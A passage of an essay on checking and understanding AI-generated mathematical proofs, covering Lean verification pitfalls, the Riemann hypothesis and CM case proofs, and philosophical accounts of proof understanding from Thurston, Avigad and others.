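A number *n* is prime if it is greater than 1 and no number strictly between 1 and *n* divides it. The theorem is that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor.

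Suppose the author leaves out `1 < n ∧` in the definition. The number 1 then counts as prime, because there are no numbers strictly between 1 and 1 to divide it. But 1 divides everything, so taking *k* = 1 proves the theorem trivially. The file compiles, the kernel accepts the proof and the list of axioms is clean. The theorem has the same name and wording as before. But Lean has verified only that every number greater than 1 has a factor that is prime or equal to 1 (or to 0, which the faulty definition also allows), and this is much weaker than the intended theorem.

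Some mistakes in a formal statement become apparent when someone tries to prove it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the statement that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. The statement compiles, but it is false, so nobody will be able to prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too strong will therefore often be noticed, but one that makes it too weak only makes the proof easier.

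So people still have to read the statement and every definition it depends on, down to material they trust. They can skip the proof and any definitions that occur only inside it, since a mistake there would keep the proof from establishing the statement. This reading takes minutes for a theorem about whole numbers, but it is a serious job for the Hodge conjecture. Mathlib does not yet have the cycle class map, which assigns to each subvariety its cohomology class, and Buzzard discusses a formal statement of the conjecture that needs over 10,000 lines of new code. A formal version of the CM case would also need a definition of complex multiplication. If that definition mistakenly covered only elliptic curves, the theorem would be trivial, because the conjecture holds for every curve.

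The definitions behind Axiom's classification theorem fill about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so if a wrong definition had removed a group from the list, the statement would be false and could not be proved. But if a wrong definition had added something to the list, the theorem could still be proved.

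### Compiling the code and trusting the kernel

Buzzard asks four questions about AI-written Lean code. The first is about the statement, and the others are whether the code compiles, whether it really proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

Compiling a large proof can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to say anything about the proof until the company lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The statement also needs checking, because a large library could change the meaning of a symbol without anyone noticing. To rule this out, someone writes the statement in a separate short file that imports only trusted definitions, and a comparison program confirms that the library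 proves exactly that statement.

Kernel bugs are rare, but they do occur. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", made with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for whole numbers. The proof relied on a kernel bug. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced it three days later to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. The false proof had also passed an outdated version of an independent checker, which had a different bug.

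Lean's developers have responded to the risk of bugs in its proof checker by adding more checkers, since a proof is unlikely to exploit different bugs in several programs at once. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that there are now 36. Breitner also built one that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. He has not yet seen an AI agent look for a bug in Lean without being asked. On present evidence, a formal proof is more likely to mislead because someone misreads the statement it proves than because it exploits a bug in the checker.

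A formal proof can also differ from the written paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that when an AI translates a paper into Lean, it can succeed by proving the theorem in a different way. They found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still holds, provided that the formal statement is right. But the mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the paper, because the written argument may have a gap that the Lean proof avoids.

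### Lean code and errors in the October release

Figures for how much of OpenAI's October release has Lean code range from 42% to 45%, mainly because some count problems and others count papers. The 42% figure is a share of the 372 problems. Buzzard's figure of around 45% is a share of the 722 papers, or about 325 papers. The two shares can differ because a problem can have several papers, some with code and some without.

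Neither figure is the share of results that Lean has confirmed. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 question in commutative algebra, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Excluding such cases leaves about 252 theorems, or 35% when set against the 722 papers. That may be why Quanta Magazine puts the share with formal proofs at about a third. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically run Buzzard's tests on the rest, although he had no reason to expect any to fail.

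The known errors are in papers without Lean code. On 7 October, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of these papers because of a single sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have caught it, because an equation with the wrong sign does not follow from the line before. But these withdrawals are weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. All three stem from one mistake, and since more than half of the papers had no Lean code, a random mistake would probably have been in one of those anyway.

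One of the withdrawn papers was about Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds, and André's reduction leads to the same kind of class in the CM case. So the model that proved the CM case made a mistake, or relied on one, in closely related work. Xie advises readers to check the signs in the CM proof too, among other things.

Retraction Watch's roundup *‘Give this paper a good review’* quotes the company's description of its changes to 14 other papers: repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and one outdated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, expected readers to find more errors. How many they find depends on how many people are reading, so a paper that has gone two months without a correction may be right or may not have had a careful reader.

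### The Riemann hypothesis, certain before anyone had read it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there is no paper, only a four-page note. Alpöge explained that written versions had come to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

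The check took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of Buzzard's questions.

- The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had carefully vetted it long before there was a proof to go with it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code, and all of them got the same file of raw proof data.
- Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
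- Lean's kernel, Breitner's checker and several programs by other people, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They worked on the raw data, which contains no program that could interfere with the check.

The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and added that they looked forward to work that would explain its ideas.

This is about as certain as mathematics gets, and it did not depend on anyone following the argument. The check went so fast because the only part people had to read was very short. A formal CM proof might be far shorter than 17 million lines and still take longer to certify, because much more of it would be definitions.

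On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the Riemann proof and two other new results by how "digested" they were. A theorem about the Euler equations of fluid flow, which has a readable proof, came first. A related theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations came second. Its strategy is clear, but its paper still needs proper writing. The Riemann proof came last, since it existed only as code. All three have Lean proofs, so they have been checked about equally well, but mathematicians understand some of them much better than others.

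The CM proof, by contrast, has a paper that specialists can read but no Lean version. People who want to understand it are in some ways better off than those who face Alpöge's code. But Tao notes that the Riemann proof at least has a human author to talk to. According to Torres, Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through the problem. Nobody outside OpenAI knows of anyone who did the same for the CM proof.

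### The Liquid Tensor Experiment, where checking taught the author something

Formalising a proof can also help people understand it. The best-known example is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which began with a theorem of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. They were rebuilding the foundations of analysis so that algebraic methods would work better there, and everything they hoped to do with the real numbers depended on this theorem. Scholze, a Fields medallist in Bonn, had written out a proof, but he was not completely sure of it and doubted that many others had gone through the details. In December 2020 he asked the Lean community to verify it.

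Johan Commelin led the team that took up the challenge. By June 2021 they had verified the part that worried Scholze most. They finished the rest in July 2022, and the proof was essentially correct.

Scholze said in June 2021 that when he issued the challenge, he did not understand why his own argument worked, and in particular why it had to leave the real numbers and pass through a more arithmetic ring of power series. The team then had to formalise a lot of convex geometry for one of the lemmas. A shape is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The theorem deals with shapes that are not convex, such as the set of points in the plane with √|*x*| + √|*y*| ≤ 1, which contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them. Seeing how much convexity the formal proof needed, Scholze realised that the argument turns a non-convex problem over the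 real numbers into a convex problem over the whole numbers. Commelin also found a simpler replacement for one of the heavier tools in the original proof.

Scholze's insight came from people who had to spell out every step and kept asking him what they needed to know. This happened at least a year before the final check, so the kernel's verdict played no part in it. When AI formalises a proof, nobody has to go through that process. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours.

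Some mathematicians think that formal proofs can teach readers as well as writers. De Moura, who created Lean, argues in slides about it that formal proofs are easier to read than ordinary papers, because a reader can click on any term to see its definition and ask an AI to explain a step. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using Lean to improve his own research, with AI doing the translation. Avigad, Buzzard and five other leading formalisers (2026) are more cautious in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They welcome a large, well-coordinated effort but think a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

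Scholze's account also suggests that a person can prove something without understanding the proof. He had found a correct argument and written it down, but by his own standard he did not yet know why it worked.

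## What it means to understand a proof

Understanding a proof can mean at least four things: following each line, stating the plan, saying why the theorem is true, and adapting the method to a new problem. Scholze, for example, could follow every line of his proof before he knew why it worked.

### Four abilities and one short proof

The identity used earlier to separate checking from understanding shows that the product of two sums of two squares is again a sum of two squares. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives two proofs of this. The first is pure algebra:

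(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²)
= *a*²*c*² + *b*²*d*² + *a*²*d*² + *b*²*c*²
= (*a*²*c*² − 2*abcd* + *b*²*d*²) + (*a*²*d*² + 2*abcd* + *b*²*c*²)
= (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)².

The third line adds and subtracts 2*abcd* for no visible reason. A reader who has only checked each line would struggle to reproduce the proof from memory and could not say what the third line is for. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that most people do not think they have understood a proof when its steps seem "engendered by caprice".

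The plan is to turn the four squares we get by expanding the product into two. The terms *a*²*c*² and *b*²*d*² would form a perfect square if we added a middle term 2*abcd*, and the other two terms need a middle term of the same size. If we give the two middle terms opposite signs, they cancel, so adding both doesn't change the sum. A reader who sees this can rebuild the proof at any time, but may still think it a coincidence that the two middle terms have the same size.

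Avigad's second proof doesn't rely on luck. The number *a*² + *b*² is the product of *a* + *bi* and its conjugate *a* − *bi*, and mathematicians call it the norm of *a* + *bi*. Exchanging *i* and −*i* throughout a calculation leaves it valid, so the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates. The norm of a product is therefore the product of the norms. Sums of two squares are norms, so the product of two of them is also a norm, and hence a sum of two squares.

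Someone who knows this reason can also predict where else the method works. With √−2 in place of *i*, the norm becomes *a*² + 2*b*², so numbers of that form should multiply in the same way, and they do:

(*a*² + 2*b*²)(*c*² + 2*d*²) = (*ac* − 2*bd*)² + 2(*ad* + *bc*)².

The product of two sums of three squares is not always a sum of three squares. For example, 3 = 1 + 1 + 1 and 5 = 4 + 1 + 0 are both sums of three squares, but their product, 15, is not. A reader who knew only the plan could also have found the new identity by trying out middle terms, so someone can adapt a method without knowing why it works.

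What counts as a reason may depend on the reader. In *Mathematical Explanation and Understanding*, D'Alessandro and Lehet (2022) hold that a piece of mathematics is explanatory if and only if it produces the right type of understanding. On this view, the second proof seems to explain nothing to someone who has never learned about complex numbers.

### Understanding as what mathematicians produce

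The most quoted account of mathematical understanding is by the American topologist William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982. He argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that they succeed to the extent that they help people think more clearly. He listed seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent, a speed and the best linear approximation near a point, and remembered learning each as something new. The differences between them start to disappear once they are written as precise formal definitions, so a formally complete text can leave out much of what its author knows.

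Thurston supported this with an example from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved several striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and wrote them up in the conventional style. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the subject, and people told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. He thought plenty of good questions remained. In his view, his papers assumed a background that few readers had. He also thought he had been wrong to suppose that people wanted answers, when they mostly wanted to understand the subject for themselves. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to about 1,200 people and gave many talks.

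As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, people who quote the essay often forget that Thurston was defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they replied that understanding comes on many levels. Informal channels might be enough for a mathematician of "extraordinary power", they wrote, but he should be careful about assuming that others need only what he does. This is a fair point, since most readers cannot fill in the details that Thurston could. He had already partly answered it in his essay, where he says he does not want to weaken the standard of proof. His foliation papers met that standard without getting the ideas across, so careful writing was not enough in that case, even if most people need it.

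Thurston's view now has wide support among mathematicians. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, quotes a declaration, signed by almost 5,000 of them, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. András Juhász of Oxford, in *AI and Mathematics* (2026), agrees that people should preserve their ability to understand mathematics, but objects to preserving unsolved problems for the sake of a familiar way of working. The two positions are compatible, since one can be glad to have the CM theorem and still want somebody to understand its proof, which is more or less what Kim said.

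### Rebuilding the plan

Thurston does not say how to tell whether a person understands a particular proof. In *Understanding in mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2024) propose that a person understands a proof if and only if she has been able to rationally reconstruct its plan. They picture a plan as a tree with the theorem at the root. Each branching splits something to be shown into several smaller things, until only single inferences remain.

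Their example is a proof that *n*² + 3*n* is even for every whole number *n*. If *n* = 2*k*, then *n*² + 3*n* = 2(2*k*² + 3*k*). If *n* = 2*k* + 1, then *n*² + 3*n* = 2(2*k*² + 5*k* + 2). The proof forms a tree of decisions, and the first is to treat even and odd numbers separately and then combine the results. Each case then branches into writing *n* in terms of *k*, expanding, and taking out a factor of 2. To understand the proof, a reader has to recover this tree and reach each decision by her own reasoning. That is easy here, since splitting into even and odd is a standard method. A checker, by contrast, takes the inferences in the order they appear and need not ask what any of them is for.

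Under this definition, we can also describe partial understanding by saying which branches of the tree a reader has rebuilt. The root of the CM proof is the claim that all Hodge classes on CM abelian varieties are algebraic. Below it are the reduction by swapping signs, the construction of a surface, the proof that an integral is not zero, and the identification of the right abelian varieties. A reader can recover this upper part of the tree from Xie's outline, but the outline doesn't explain why one should expect the integral to stay nonzero while the complex structure changes, so the reader is missing a decision on which everything else depends.

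Hamami and Morris's own example shows a weakness in their definition. A reader may rebuild the whole plan of the proof without noticing that *n*² + 3*n* = *n*(*n* + 3), where one factor must be even because the two differ by an odd number. She then fully understands the proof by their definition but has missed the simplest reason why the theorem is true. Hamami and Morris can reply that they set out to define understanding a proof, which they regard as usually a precondition for understanding why a theorem is true. That answers the objection, but it also means that a mathematician could understand a proof completely, in their sense, and still reasonably look for a better one.

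### Being able to do things with a proof

For Avigad, to understand a piece of mathematics is to have certain abilities. If we ask a teacher what it means that a student understands complex analysis, the teacher will describe problems the student can solve. In a 2008 paper Avigad listed eleven abilities that people associate with understanding a proof. They include answering challenges to its correctness, giving an overview, separating the key points from the routine ones, saying where the proof needs each hypothesis, and suggesting generalisations. Hamami and Morris sort the list and find that five abilities concern plans. They class the ability to generalise under checking proofs. This seems wrong for the sums of squares, where one can check every line and have no idea that *a*² + 2*b*² behaves the same way.

 

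An obvious objection is that abilities are only symptoms of understanding. A student can learn to produce the right answers by rote, and education researchers distinguish this procedural knowledge from the conceptual knowledge that carries over to new problems. Avigad replies that the objection treats abilities too coarsely, because some are built from others. Adding long numbers, for example, is built from adding single digits and keeping track of place value. He argues that if we describe this whole structure, including the ability to handle unfamiliar cases, we also explain why one student can solve a new problem and another can't. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021) also argue, in *The Mark of Understanding*, that abilities are the proper mark of understanding.

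Avigad deliberately leaves open who or what has the abilities, which may belong to students, experts, communities or neural networks. So OpenAI's model might itself count as understanding the CM proof if it could answer challenges and generalise the argument. Kim was presumably talking about people, so this would not remove his worry. But the problem would become how to pass the model's understanding on to people, rather than how to find an understanding that does not exist yet.

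Buzzard has a shorter test, which Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. By this test, a person understands a result if its idea fits in her head and she could work the result out again from there. Buzzard was commenting on a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that an AI model had found in July. According to the conjecture, a map given by polynomials is reversible if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. In the counterexample the determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same place, so it is not reversible. Anyone can confirm this by calculation, but the calculation alone would not enable them to work out the example again, as Buzzard's test requires. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem, said that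 it would also be nice "to be able to tell a story".

Buzzard's test requires only that the idea of a proof fit in one's head, since a trained person can work out the routine steps again when needed. This makes the test less strict than it may seem for a proof of several hundred pages, which hardly anyone could regenerate in full. Thurston said that when he read papers in his own field, once he had the idea, he often felt he could write out the formal part more easily than decipher the author's version. For a proof with many separate ideas, one can apply the test to each part.

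### One person, a group or nobody

"Nobody understands this proof" can mean that no single person understands all of it, or that it has a part that no one understands. If one specialist understands only the first half of a proof and another understands only the second half, only the first claim is true.

Mathematicians are often in the first situation. Thurston wrote that mathematical knowledge is embedded "in the minds and in the social fabric" of a community, and that as a student he could check a doubtful claim by asking people, who either explained it or sent him to someone else. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of his proof about three-dimensional spaces to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and for other parts it was the other way round.

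To understand a proof, a group with an expert on each part also needs somebody who knows how the parts fit together and exactly what each part must supply to the next. Avigad compares a well-organised theory to modular software, in which a programmer can use a component without knowing how it works inside, provided the description of what it does is precise. A group can also lose its understanding over time. When Thurston wrote his essay, he thought that few mathematicians understood anything close to the 1970s state of the art in foliations, although the papers were still in the library.

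A specialist in theta series and a specialist in Shimura varieties could together understand the whole CM proof, even if neither understood all of it alone. Kim is asking about individuals, so he would still be right to say that he knew of nobody who understood it all.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with extensive help from a computer.

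The plan of their proof is simple. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. This map cannot contain a country with three or fewer neighbours. If it did, we could shrink that country to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that none of its neighbours uses. An arrangement of countries is reducible if, like a country with three or fewer neighbours, it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. A set of arrangements is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. If every arrangement in some unavoidable set is reducible, no smallest counterexample can exist, and the theorem follows.

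Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Alfred Kempe used this fact in a proof he published in 1879, which needed very few arrangements, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found that the proof failed for countries with five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced that single case with nearly two thousand larger arrangements and used more than a thousand hours of computer time to check that all of them were reducible.

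Many people know the plan of this proof but nobody has followed every line, which is the reverse of the problem with the sums of squares. People can describe how the computer checks one arrangement, and they can adapt the method to other problems. But nobody has a short explanation of why the large set works, or a view of the cases that would make the outcome seem expected.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted this proof had changed what they meant by a proof. Until then, he said, a mathematician could always survey a proof, or go over it from beginning to end. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this one, so people believed the theorem partly because of an experiment with a machine. He imagined a Martian genius named Simon, who at first gives ordinary proofs but later, when they become too long for anyone else, just announces results. The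 Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer was much like appealing to Simon.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. If so, Appel and Haken changed only how proofs are checked. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that ordinary proofs also rest on experience, because anyone who accepts a long hand calculation trusts that whoever did it was reliable. Both replies seem right about correctness, and later work strengthened them. In the 1990s a new proof needed only 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

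The formal proof did not supply the missing reason. Thurston thought the controversy had really been about that lack, since few people doubted the theorem and many wanted to understand it. Tymoczko's argument therefore gives little cause now to doubt that the theorem is true, but it does describe a proof with a part that nobody understands.

### The abc dispute

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with no common factor such that *a* + *b* = *c*. It says that the product of the different primes that divide any of the three is rarely much smaller than *c*. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product, 30, is slightly smaller than 32. More precisely, for any exponent greater than 1, *c* exceeds the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

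In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages long in total, in which he claimed to prove the conjecture using a new theory of his own. A few mathematicians, most of them close to Mochizuki, said they had studied and understood the theory. Most number theorists who tried could not get far. In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing it with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki answered that they had misunderstood the theory by treating certain objects as identical when the theory must keep them distinct. A journal published by his institute printed the papers in 2021, but this persuaded few of the sceptics.

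Hamami and Morris's definition shows where the two sides disagree. Scholze and Stix could state what the corollary was supposed to do in the plan but could find no reasoning that led to it, while the defenders say that they can. The first ability on Avigad's list is answering challenges to a proof's correctness. The sceptics think Mochizuki failed to do this, and he thinks he succeeded. So an outsider cannot settle the matter simply by asking whether somebody has the ability, because the two sides disagree about whether the answers were good.

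A feeling of understanding is weak evidence here. If the corollary has a real gap, the defenders may understand the intended argument very well, but there is no proof for them to understand. If it has no gap, they understand something that able colleagues failed to learn even after days of conversation with the author. The second possibility is not absurd, since Thurston's ideas were also foreign to most topologists at first. But his listeners learned them over a few years of notes, seminars and talks, and could then explain them to others. Each new person who masters an idea in this way is a partly independent check on the others.

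### When there is no author to ask

In both cases, people could question the authors. Appel and Haken could explain how they had chosen their arrangements and what their program did. Mochizuki met his critics in person, and although they did not agree, they found the exact step on which they disagreed. Such questioning is normally possible with human proofs. Bessis points out in *The fall of the theorem economy* that people usually prove theorems by developing concepts, which makes their proofs intelligible at least to themselves.

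This is not always so with a model. Bessis quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt on the solutions AI systems gave to ten research questions in February 2026. Litt could usually identify the main ideas and obstacles in the human solutions, but found them "often completely unclear" in the AI ones. Human authors also tended to invent useful terms along the way, which the models usually did not do. The models of October were much stronger, but Calegari's complaint about the writing in OpenAI's papers suggests that this difficulty remained.

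Some of the people at OpenAI who worked on the October release may be able to explain parts of it. But the papers name no human author, as Friedman notes in Proofs and Prompts and Wilton had also complained, so a reader does not know whom to ask. In September theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics on the social network Mastodon, had objected to an offer to let an outside mathematician write up an AI proof of more than 100 pages, because it put the whole burden of digesting the proof on him. TheHigherGeometer called this "a monumental and thankless effort" that the company's own employees should undertake.

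### Asking a model to explain

The remaining option is to ask a model to explain the proof. Some mathematicians already do this with other material; Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking models to explain unfamiliar mathematics. In October, a commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer found most or all of OpenAI's papers hard to read, even for experts. Somebody had asked Claude to write a better version of one of them, and it did. The commentator wondered why OpenAI had not done the same.

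A model has some advantages over a human author. It is available to everyone and does not tire of questions. It can also explain the same step differently to topologists and analysts, which Thurston had to do in person. He thought conversation conveys mathematics much faster than papers partly because it goes both ways, which lets people concentrate on what needs the most attention. A conversation with a model also goes both ways, although it lacks gestures.

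A model's explanation of a proof can be useful even if it is not a true account of how the proof came about. OpenAI has not released the model that proved the CM case, so a reader would have to ask a different one, which would have only the paper to work from. Even the original model might give a tidy story that did not match its search. But Hamami and Morris allow a reader to treat a proof *as if* a rational planner had produced it, whether or not that is true. For some of Euler's and Gauss's proofs, later mathematicians found plans that Euler and Gauss could not have had, because the plans use group theory. A reader can test whether a plan works without knowing where it came from. Still, some of what an author knows is lost, such as which simpler approaches failed and why.

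The more serious risk is that the explanation is wrong and convincing. Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He does not treat their agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent. If three models each miss a certain mistake one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But if they tend to miss the same mistakes, all three could miss it almost one time in ten. When a theorem has a sound Lean proof, a bad explanation would mislead people about why the theorem is true, but the theorem would still be true. The CM proof has no such formal check, so a reader who asks a model why the integral stays nonzero has to check the answer without help from a computer.

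Readers can therefore get much of what they would get from an author by asking a model, but they have to do more of the checking. They also do not understand the proof until they can manage without the model. After reading Avigad's second proof, a person can predict what happens with *a*² + 2*b*² without looking back at it. A comparable test for the CM proof would be whether a specialist could explain at a blackboard why the integral does not vanish, and answer questions from people who had read the paper.

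## Whether one may build on a proof nobody understands

Until some specialist can do that, number theorists have to decide whether to use the CM case anyway. Relying on a theorem's statement without following its proof is black-box use, and the argument for allowing it here has three premises:

- Mathematicians already cite theorems whose proofs they have not read.
- What justifies them is that they have reliable grounds for thinking the theorem true.
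- A sound check supplies such grounds, whether or not anybody understands the proof.

It follows that mathematicians may use a theorem whose proof nobody understands, provided the proof has passed a sound check.

### Trust between mathematicians

Mathematicians cite proofs they have not read. A paper on Shimura varieties can depend on thousands of pages by other people, and an author who insisted on reading them all would never finish. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that such dependence is normal in research and is not a failure of rigour. He relied on the principle that if A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe something, then A has good reasons to believe it too. A does not need to have B's reasons, or even be able to follow them, but does need to think that B is truthful, competent, careful and realistic about the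 limits of B's own knowledge.

Suppose a number theorist uses Deligne's theorem on absolute Hodge classes without having read the proof. She trusts colleagues, who may trust other colleagues, but the chain ends with people who have followed the argument. For the CM case, there may be no such people. A user might rely on a paper that calls the theorem proved, and its authors might rely on OpenAI. If none of them has worked through the proof, everybody is trusting someone who can't explain why the theorem holds.

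One competent person checking the proof line by line would be enough to justify others in relying on it. Hardwig's principle requires the person relied on to have good reasons for believing the theorem, and a referee who verifies every step has them even without seeing why the theorem is true. So the ordinary practice of citing unread work supports using a proof that nobody understands, provided someone has checked it.

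Mathematicians do expect a proof's authors to do more than check it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by AGMAI, the advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the October release, describes the norm that authors should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. But this norm is for people who present a proof as their own. Someone who cites the CM case is not doing that, just as someone who cites Deligne is not claiming to be able to lecture on his proof.

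### Proofs that any expert can verify

It is less obvious that reliable grounds are enough, because mathematicians refuse to count some very reliable evidence as proof. To test whether a large odd number *n* is prime, one can pick a random smaller number and do a quick calculation with it. If *n* is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible choices will reveal this, so *n* has less than one chance in 10³⁰ of passing 50 such tests. Few long proofs in journals are that reliable, yet mathematicians do not accept passing 50 tests as a proof that *n* is prime.

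Kenny Easwaran's explanation, in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), is that mathematicians want proofs to be transferable. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced of the theorem just by considering the steps on the page. A list of 50 test numbers is not transferable. If *n* is not prime, a dishonest author could search for numbers that hide this, and a reader cannot tell from the list whether the numbers were chosen at random, so she would have to trust the author. She could rerun the test with her own random numbers, but then she would be relying on her own experiment.

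If Easwaran is right, the grounds for using a theorem should be open to anyone with the necessary training. OpenAI's CM manuscript is an ordinary written argument, so if it is correct and complete, experts could in principle convince themselves from the text alone. A Lean proof is a harder case, because nobody could become convinced of the Riemann hypothesis by considering 17 million lines of code one at a time. But a reader of that proof does not have to trust the author either, because she can run the checker herself, and the check involves no random choices that the author could have rigged. She does have to trust the checker, a small program that many people have read. A Lean proof therefore seems to serve the purpose of Easwaran's requirement even if it stretches the definition.

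In *After Math*, the philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish proof in a logical sense, which a machine can check, from intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use. They think that a real solution to a mathematical problem needs both, and that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, including its Lean code, may so far be only an answer. They are just as critical of an inspiring argument that is too incomplete to show that the theorem is true. By their standard, the CM case may have an answer but not yet a solution. That is a reasonable way to use the word "solution", but it doesn't affect whether one may use the result as a black box, because someone who needs the CM case as a premise in another proof needs only the answer.

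### What a computer check supplies

The philosopher Tyler Burge defended relying on machines in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He argued that people are entitled to accept a claim that they understand and that is presented as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Burge extends this entitlement from human sources to computers, so a mathematician who accepts a theorem because a computer has proved it can know it in much the same way as one who heard it from a colleague. Tymoczko, by contrast, thought such a mathematician was relying on an experiment.

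Burge's entitlement is only a default, and there are reasons to suspend it for the CM manuscript. OpenAI warned that papers without Lean code might have problems, and one of the three papers it withdrew was about closely related classes. Well-formed mathematical prose is also weaker evidence of careful thought when a model wrote it, because a model can write it as easily for a bad argument as for a good one. A Lean proof of the right statement would remove these doubts, but none is on record for the CM case. So the premise about sound checks may be true and still not help Kim yet.

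Richard DeMillo, a computer scientist who co-wrote a well-known 1979 critique of program verification, is suspicious even of Lean proofs. On his blog, in Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), he complains of a "new technical faction" that treats machine-checked proofs as beyond doubt and bypasses the debate that makes mathematics reliable. He keeps a record of bugs in checkers and of formal statements that fail to capture what people meant. Such failures do happen, but the check of the Riemann hypothesis was also a social process involving dozens of people. They skipped only following the argument, which they did not need to do to establish that it was correct.

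Computer scientists can already use one theorem in this way. Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to approximate. One is to divide a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method found in the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee more, unless a large class of problems that researchers believe to be hard is easy. For about two decades, researchers proved theorems of the form "if the Unique Games Conjecture holds, then ...".

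The October release contained a proof of the conjecture with a Lean version. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the released proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper too badly written to read without AI help and its central construction bizarre. But if the Lean statement correctly expresses the conjecture, all the theorems that assumed it are now unconditional, and it would be strange to ask the people who proved them to wait until someone understands the proof.

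### The classification of finite simple groups

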